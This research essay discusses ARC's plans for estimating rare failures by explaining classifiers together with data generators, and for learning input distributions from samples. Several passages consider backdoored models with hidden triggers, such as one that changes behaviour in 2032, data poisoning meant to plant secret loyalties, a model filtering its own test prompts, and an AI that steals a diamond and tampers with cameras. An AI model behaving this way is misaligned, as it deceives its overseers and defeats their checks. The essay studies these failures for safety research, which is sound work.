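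The commenter's argument about compute depends on whether the developer needed the generator. Suppose training the classifier takes 1 unit of compute and training the generator takes 20. The table shows the extra compute required for a fully explained pair.

| Cost of explaining | Extra cost if the generator was needed anyway | Extra cost if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 2.1 units on top of 21 (10%) | 22.1 units on top of 1 (2,210%) |
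| 100% of training | 21 units on top of 21 (100%) | 41 units on top of 1 (4,100%) |

Language models are the commenter's strongest case. Pre-training produces a network that can continue almost any text, including text written by users, so the developer already has a generator of realistic prompts. ARC intends to explain this network anyway. By contrast, a hospital that wants to check a classifier for chest X-rays has no other use for an X-ray generator, which may be many times the size of the classifier.

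The reply also assumes that explaining stays manageable as networks grow. If the work of explaining a network rose with the square of its size, the 464-million-parameter generator would take about 330 times as much work to explain as ResNet-50, not 18 times. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano hopes that gradient descent can explain what gradient descent discovers, and he calls this a bold hypothesis about how the work of finding and the work of explaining grow. His evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. If he is wrong, explaining the classifier alone may already take too much work, and adding the generator would take even more.

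### Where the chain of generators ends

Matolcsi's answer suggests a regress. Researchers replace real pictures with a generator to explain a classifier's behaviour on them, but they need the distribution of real pictures again to explain why the generator's pictures are realistic. If they replaced that distribution with a second generator, they would have to explain why its pictures are realistic too.

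This regress does not affect the composed network's average output, which depends only on two fixed sets of weights. An estimator has to take into account what the generator does, but not why its pictures look like real ones. Similarly, one can calculate how often a loaded die shows a six from its shape and weight without knowing why somebody loaded it.

The "train and explain" conjecture still covers a generator that learns from real data, because we can treat a fixed collection of training photographs as part of the training procedure. The matching explaining procedure can then use the same photographs. The conjecture does not include a method for finding that procedure, so Matolcsi's question about what to explain during pre-training remains open.

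The regress is a serious problem if the aim is to explain why the classifier works on real pictures. Adding generators cannot solve it, because each new generator would turn the success of the previous one into a formal statement but leave its own success unexplained. The total effort need not be infinite. If each generator took half as much effort as the one before, even an endless chain would take only twice as much as the first. But each generator would then probably have to be judged against a cruder imitation of reality. For a fair test, the next generator would probably need to be at least as good, and ten of them could easily take ten times as much effort as one.

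The chain of explanations can end where no real data are involved. AlphaZero's positions come from the rules of the game and its own play, so a human-written program supplies everything outside the network. When real data are involved, the chain has to end with facts about the data that researchers learn from observation and take as given.

An ARC researcher conceded in the same 2025 discussion that any realistic application of the work to alignment would have to deal with such facts. The only possible exception ARC had thought of was estimating rare failures when both the input distribution and the definition of failure are formal. The composed network fits this description. ARC did not find the exception especially compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, so the explanation would have to be limited to whatever affects the formally defined failure, and it was unclear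 whether even this limited explanation could avoid relying on facts learned from observation. An answer about a formal distribution is also less useful than one about real inputs.

### Capacity allocation

Matolcsi's worry about waste is an example of what he calls the capacity allocation problem. In the plan he describes, the explaining procedure can use only a set percentage of the model's training compute. A loss function scores the explanation, and the procedure works first on whatever is easiest to explain and most important to the score. ARC hoped the procedure would explain everything that could hide deception before it ran out of compute.

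The score is hard to design. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned the theory of gravity. Most people would prefer an explanation that derives both facts from gravity. If the score rewards this, the procedure may use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory. Such discoveries can take arbitrarily more compute than training did, because the model never made them.

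There are many similar ways to waste effort on an image generator. For example, the generator may have learned separately how shadows fall beside trees and beside people, without any general representation of sunlight. The explaining procedure could spend a long time working out the geometry that connects the two cases, even if the classifier responds only to whiskers.

One response is to work backwards from the output. ARC considered joining a model to a catastrophe detector and tracing the detector's output back to the parts of the model that affect it. The detector might be a weaker but trusted model that takes a long time to examine each action. In a composed network, this would mean starting with the classifier's score and explaining only the parts of the generator that affect it. Matolcsi says that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back, and he did not think that assuming a detector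 had brought the problem much closer to a solution.

Using gradients to decide which parts of the generator to explain would avoid wasting effort on irrelevant fur, but it could miss a hidden trigger in the classifier, which is the kind of failure that makes a mechanistic estimate worth having. Gradients show which parts of the generator affect the classifier's score on sampled pictures, and a mechanistic method may use samples to decide what to examine. But if the ReLU units that detect the trigger output zero on every sampled picture, their gradients would also be zero, and the method would devote no effort to the trigger.

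Another participant in the 2025 discussion argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model has too few parameters to memorise every fact. It memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it can replace separate facts about falling apples and falling pears with a more general rule. Gradient descent does this without anyone specifying which facts to memorise and which to generalise. If the score for explanations worked in parallel with training, the explanation would take as given only what the model takes as given. That would exclude deliberate deception, which results from the model's own reasoning.

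The sceptical reply was that gradient descent puts capacity wherever it improves performance, and explaining hidden scheming doesn't improve the model's performance. The score would therefore have to reward explaining the scheming without also rewarding explanations of countless other details that don't affect performance.

### Explaining everything the network has learned

In 2026 an ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi's post in a comment, writing that ARC no longer expects to need anything like capacity allocation when it searches for explanations. The researcher had recently returned to ARC, so this was apparently Christiano.

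In 2025 ARC imagined an estimator that received a separate argument for each quantity. It now imagines a family of estimators, G_m, where m is the computing budget, that use one piece of advice to answer many questions. The explaining procedure builds this advice during training to describe the structure of the network itself, without knowing the questions. The advice omits details that have no structure. The estimator works these out as m grows, just as it would work through the 1,024 cases of the circuit in which only 10 input bits matter.

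For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that can answer typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

This would limit the waste that worried Matolcsi. The advice only has to make estimates about the network accurate. It could describe what the generator has learned about tree shadows and human shadows separately, just as the generator stores them, without deriving either from the geometry of sunlight. But it would have to cover both, along with everything else the generator has learned. If the advice's length is proportional to the number of parameters, 95% of it in the ResNet-50 example would describe the generator, including many things the classifier doesn't use.

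The advantage is that the advice explaining the generator could be reused. Only the first classifier would require it to be written, and each later one would need only its own extra advice. If choosing ResNet-50 as the classifier counts as a specific question, stating it takes about 410 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, so the extra advice would be about as long as the classifier. Finding the extra advice could still be difficult. For the classifier that recognises strings made from a 20-bit seed, the extra advice is a single line, but an explanation of the generator alone would not contain it.

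The comment acknowledges that the new plan is more ambitious. ARC had previously expected to take some facts about a network's calculations as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. This was worrying because it left no clear reason not to take "the model tells the truth" as given too. ARC now wants to use a chess model's weights to predict how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. The explanation of a generator inside a composed network has to meet the same standard, even for small calculations such as the one that leads a text generator to write "Obama" after "Barack".

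Nobody has yet shown that such advice can be produced with a practical amount of compute for a network as large as an image generator. The principle limits the compute to a constant multiple of what training used, but it doesn't specify the constant. The constant could be 2 or 1,000, and 1,000 would hardly be practical for a large generator.

The comment leaves one allocation problem unsolved, that of deciding which facts about the data to learn. ARC wants to learn roughly the same facts as the AI system it is explaining. But a generator trained separately learns whatever makes its pictures more realistic, whether or not the classifier uses it.

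## Can the data be learned from samples while only the classifier is explained?

In the composed network, the generator's weights stand in for the data, and a mechanistic estimate has to account for all of them. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, set out a different plan in *A Mike's-Eye View* (2026). Researchers would learn the input distribution statistically from samples and explain only the classifier mechanistically.

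The plan has three steps:

1. Assume a family of possible input distributions, with a prior that says how plausible each one is before anyone looks at the data.
2. Use T samples of real inputs to work out which members of the family fit.
3. Calculate the classifier's average output on the fitted distribution from its weights.

One of Winer's example families contains all Gaussians, with any mean equally likely and covariances that follow a power law. Another contains every distribution produced by passing Gaussian noise through a diffusion model of a certain depth whose parameters are independent Gaussian draws. He thinks that with a family like these, one can often do better than running the classifier on the samples, while using less computation and fewer samples.

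Learning the data distribution from samples requires assuming a family of distributions. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures contain about 154 million pixel values, but a distribution over pictures of that size has about 4.8 billion third-order cumulants. Something other than the data must determine most of these cumulants, and in Winer's plan that is the prior.

A fitted diffusion model is a trained generator g, so using one leads back towards the composed network, and the third step has all the difficulties of estimating the average of f(g(z)). Researchers avoid more work if they are allowed to measure facts about the inputs directly from samples. They could then measure the means and covariances of real photographs and start cumulant propagation at the classifier's first layer, without a generator.

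According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues did something close to this in 2022. They described each category of input by its own cumulants and used them to train small networks on tasks such as MNIST, mostly tracking only means and covariances. These describe handwritten digits unusually well, but photographs would need a richer family of distributions.

### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

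In Winer's simplest case, the inputs come from a one-dimensional Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Let the variance be 1 and the true mean 0, and let f return 1 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is then the normal tail probability 1 − Φ(2), or about 0.0228.

Averaging f over T samples gives an estimate with variance 0.0228 × 0.9772 / T, or about 0.0222/T. Another estimate is 1 − Φ(2 − m), where m is the mean of the samples and has variance 1/T. When m is close to 0, a small error in m changes this estimate by about 0.054 times as much, because 0.054 is the height of the bell curve at 2. The variance of the estimate is therefore about 0.054²/T, or 0.0029/T, which is 7.6 times smaller, so a thousand samples used this way give about the same variance as 7,600 used to average f.

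The difference arises because averaging f records only whether each x was above 2, so 1.9 and −3 count the same, while the sample mean uses every value in full. For any f in this setting, the gain from fitting the mean is 1 divided by the squared correlation between x and f(x). A squared correlation can't exceed 1, so with a reasonably large T, fitting the mean never does worse. If f(x) is x, the two methods perform the same calculation and do equally well.

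The gain grows quickly as the event gets rarer:

| Threshold | True probability | Variance, averaging f | Variance, fitting the mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0222/T | 0.0029/T | 7.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵/T | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸/T | about 1,770 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰/T | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷/T | about 27 million |

With 1,000 samples and a threshold of 4, averaging f gives zero about 97% of the time, while the fitted estimate is typically off by about 13% of the true probability. If the variance must also be estimated from the samples, the gain falls to about 2.5 for a threshold of 2 and about 200 for a threshold of 4.

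However, almost none of those 1,000 samples lie near 4. The answer there comes from the formula for the bell curve, so it is reliable only if the formula holds that far out. Suppose that one input in a thousand comes from a wider Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of exceeding 2 barely changes, from 0.0228 to 0.0231, but the probability of exceeding 4 is nearly 8 times the fitted answer, and the probability of exceeding 6 is over 100,000 times.

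The problem would often not show in the samples, because about six in ten data sets of 1,000 inputs would contain no value further than 4 from zero. Averaging f over so few inputs would often miss it too, but that average would approach the right answer as the data grew, whereas the fitted estimate would converge to the wrong one unless somebody noticed and chose another family. The fitted Gaussian in effect replaces the real inputs, and it can pass the replacement test for a common output while failing it badly for a rare one.

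### How much a fitted generator adds to its data

Particle physicists have studied the same question with neural generators, which they train on simulated collisions, or "events", to produce more of them. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) found in *GANplifying Event Samples* that the generated data add statistical precision to the training sample in simple examples, including a curve with two humps, a ring and spherical shells in higher dimensions.

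*Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) compares two ways of learning a distribution from a sample of 100 events. A function fitted to the sample describes the true distribution about as well as 500 events would. When a generative adversarial network is trained on the same sample, its first 100 generated events describe the distribution as well as 100 training events, its first 1,000 as well as 200, and no number of them as well as 300. It makes sense that the fitted function gains more when its assumed shape is right, since the network assumes little more than smoothness.

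Smoothness helps with some quantities but not others. In *Calomplification* (2022), a network trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers generated a million new ones. These captured fine details of the distribution as accurately as a simulated sample up to 50 times the size of the training set. But the study also concludes that the network adds no global information and would not improve an estimate of a Gaussian's mean. Fitting also gains nothing in the case f(x) = x.

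*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) says that a model "amplifies" its data if a large enough generated set is closer to the true distribution than the training set is. Without amplification, the training data are more precise, however much the model generates. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) notes that the size of the effect depends on how closeness is measured. For Winer's plan, the relevant measure is the error in one classifier's average output. A generator could capture the shape of a histogram as precisely as a real sample 50 times the size of its training set, yet give no information about a failure that no training example resembles.

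Researchers can use a generator's gain to state a smaller uncertainty in their results only if they know the size of the gain beforehand. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) describes a contrived analysis that always discards half of its simulated events. A generator trained on all of them can supply as many new ones as the analysis needs, so it doubles the useful data. Physicists could rely on this factor of two because they know exactly how the analysis discards data. In the one-dimensional example, the factor of 7.6 follows from the assumption of a Gaussian with known variance. Nobody has a similar calculation for photographs and a family of diffusion models.

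### Why treat the data more leniently than the model?

Winer's plan assumes that unseen inputs resemble seen ones, which seems to break ARC's own rule against assuming this about unseen cases. Winer admits that the meaning of "mechanistic" is even more confusing here than elsewhere. He defends the plan by arguing that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature that way. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals for signs of danger, but can safely study the source of the data from the outside.

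This is convincing for photographs of animals, because nobody chose how often whiskers appear in them to make a classifier seem safer than it is.

Much text comes from people who want something from the reader, such as sellers who write flattering reviews of their own products and spammers who word their messages to get past filters. A random sample of this month's spam still represents this month's spam. But sampling becomes misleading when the writers know which messages researchers will sample, or change what they write after the sample is taken. People who look for jailbreaks change what they write in this way, so researchers would have to keep refitting the distribution after a model's release.

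Text from other AI systems is a harder case, because gradient descent has also optimised its source. Suppose an assistant exchanges emails with another company's AI agent, and that agent changes its behaviour once the date reaches 2032, like the model in Hilton's hypothetical example. Emails from earlier years would contain no sign of the change. ARC's reason for not judging the assistant by samples applies equally to the agent. If researchers had the agent's weights, they could treat it as a generator and explain it together with the assistant, but the other company will usually keep them private. The stricter standard should arguably apply to anything that training may have selected for passing tests, even when its output reaches the assistant as data.

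In a footnote, Winer allows for one exception, data poisoning, which is the deliberate planting of harmful training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers (foreign states, AI company employees, misaligned AI systems or some combination) who want to give an AI system a secret loyalty that would later help them seize power. A random sample will usually miss the poisoned documents if they are rare enough. An attacker can also deliberately choose inputs in the region where the fitted family is wrong, whereas natural inputs would fall there only by chance.

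Explaining the model mechanistically would still help against such an attack. If poisoned training data had taught the model to respond to a trigger, the weights would encode the trigger, and a good explanation should include it. But the estimated probability of catastrophe also depends on how often the trigger appears, which would be practically never under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. Training the model to lower this estimate would then do little to remove the trigger. ARC's proposed search for distributions that make catastrophe more likely is meant for such cases, and when there is an adversary, it matters more than fitting past data accurately.

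### "Barack" is followed by "Obama"

Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". Matolcsi uses this to show that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. One could trace the cause to the 2008 election, then to the economic and political conditions that decided it, and eventually to the Big Bang. The weights contain only the regularity that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

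ARC calls such facts empirical regularities. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a 2024 overview, describes them as cases where some weights may have no explanation beyond being tuned to match an average. It counts the value of a chess queen among them, but ARC no longer does.

Matolcsi worried that there would be no clear limit on which regularities an explanation could accept. Suppose a model has behaved nicely in every test in which the prompt asked it to. An explanation could accept that regularity as one more brute fact, but it would then be useless for safety, because a deceptive model would show the same regularity. He suspected that ARC's programme was most likely to fail on empirical regularities, and he noticed that colleagues often set aside their hardest questions until someone had dealt with this problem.

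ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi rules this out because only facts about the data can be brute facts, and whether a model behaves nicely on a particular prompt is a matter of computation.

This leaves a loophole, which the reply also discusses. Someone could describe the data as "random prompts, except that whenever the model M would misbehave on one, we discard it and draw another". Formally, this is a statement about the data, and it implies that M never misbehaves. The reply answers that facts about the data should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, but the statement about discarded prompts is about as complicated as M itself, because it includes M.

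This preference could be strong. If M has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, the statement takes about 16 trillion bits. Suppose a simpler description of the data implies that M behaves nicely on 90% of prompts, but M has behaved nicely on every prompt tested. Each test then favours the longer statement by about 0.15 bits, so a learner that weighs the length of a hypothesis against the evidence would need about 100 trillion tests before it preferred the longer statement.

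The calculation assumes that the learner has to write out M in full. But an estimator already has M's weights, so "discard the prompt if M misbehaves" is a very short instruction. The rule therefore works only if a description of the data can't refer to the model under study. Developers also use models to filter data, so the complicated statement may be true. If M had filtered its own test prompts, it would look safer on them than on real users' prompts.

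A list of a randomly chosen function's inputs and outputs has no explanation shorter than the list itself, a point conceded in the reply. ARC hopes to do better with models that do more interesting work, with internal machinery for planning, memory and inference. It would like to explain such a model's performance with a very large collection of simple facts about the data. These facts would correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters, and the rest would follow by deduction.

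### Learning about the data without testing the model

According to the reply, separating "learning about the data distribution" from "testing computational machinery" still needs real work. The separation is easy in the one-dimensional example, where the mean of x is a fact about the data and the threshold of 2 is a fact about f. But "f returns 1 on 2.3% of the samples" combines both kinds of fact, and an estimate based on it would be a sampling estimate.

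Facts about the data are harder to separate from facts about the classifier in a deep network. Suppose one unit responds to whiskers and another to pointed ears, and both are active on the same photographs in a sample of 1,000. Whiskers and pointed ears may tend to appear together, which researchers are allowed to learn from data. Or the two units may share an input elsewhere in the network, which researchers have to find in the weights. Counting how often both units are active doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Winer's rules forbid inferring a correlation between units from a sample like this.

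ARC's current idea is to represent facts about the environment with the flexible methods machine learning already uses, and to train these representations to predict various "intermediate quantities" instead of raw bits. This could save a lot of work, since explaining a classifier that responds only to whiskers doesn't require a model of every pixel. But the natural intermediate quantities for whiskers are the activations of the classifier's own units. A fact about how often those activations occur refers to the classifier, which a simple description of the data was supposed to avoid. ARC has not published a rule for which quantities are allowed.

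The learned facts also have to hold for new inputs. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that researchers can't characterise the real world formally without learned hypotheses, and that these need to generalise well. He wants to keep that requirement separate from the mechanistic analysis of how an agent behaves if the hypotheses are true. If a trigger depends on the year 2032, analysing the agent could reveal what it does when that year arrives. Whether the estimate gives that year a realistic probability depends on how the hypothesis extrapolates beyond the years in the data. A Gaussian extrapolates by a formula that anyone can inspect, while a neural network trained to predict dates may extrapolate in ways that nobody expected.

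### Tools and people

An AI agent that runs code, searches the web or talks to people depends on things outside its weights. Matolcsi points out that an explanation for its success at a task would have to cover why the Python interpreter works, what is on the internet and how people behave. When he worked at ARC, its answer was that the explanation only needs to contain as much information about these things as the model does. He never understood how this fitted with the aim of explaining the agent's real success, since such an explanation seemed to show only why the agent expects to succeed.

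The 2026 reply says the aim is still to explain real success. The explanation would take facts about the environment as given, for example that typing an expression into a calculator returns the right result. ARC would learn whatever facts it needs to predict the model's training loss, the score that training is meant to lower. The reply says this should cover at least everything the model could have learned about the environment, because the model learns by lowering the same score.

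That argument is weaker for rare events. A calculator that is wrong once in a billion uses would hardly change the loss, so reducing the loss wouldn't require the explanation to include the fault. This may be acceptable by ARC's standard, because the model couldn't have learned about the fault from its training either, and so couldn't plan around it. But the fault could still cause an accident, and an estimate of that risk would be too low if it left the fault out.

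Other agents create a further problem, which Matolcsi calls "teleological explanation". People usually explain why there is food in a shop each morning by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job, rather than by tracing the deliveries. An explanation of an AI agent that works with people will probably need steps like this. But suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and the evidence that the diamond is safe comes from cameras. The explanation that the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond fits the pictures equally well if the system has stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras. Matolcsi could not see how to distinguish the acceptable explanation from the dangerous one.

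He raises the same concern about a system that hires people or designs another AI system to do its work. The 2026 reply agrees that researchers would be uncertain whether the new system was aligned, and adds that the first system would be uncertain too. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system will solve the problem for the systems it builds. For people in the loop, there is no formal proposal beyond learning their behaviour from data, which works only if they continue to behave as they did in the samples.

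### What ARC has done so far

Very little of this has been worked out mathematically. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, but that within a few months the problem went from one nobody there knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions that ARC hadn't got around to. Wu and colleagues list input distributions known only through samples among the key remaining challenges. ARC's blog has no later post on the subject.

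Christiano places the work in a second phase, which would extend the methods from the exactly defined computations of the first phase to things people observe in the world. According to the 2026 reply, ARC should be able to test its ideas about data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and if the programme fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. Matolcsi holds nearly the opposite view, that the programme is most likely to fail on the data. In 2025 an ARC researcher thought it worthwhile to work on both problems in parallel to some extent, but by 2026 the plan was to set the data aside until the explanations worked.
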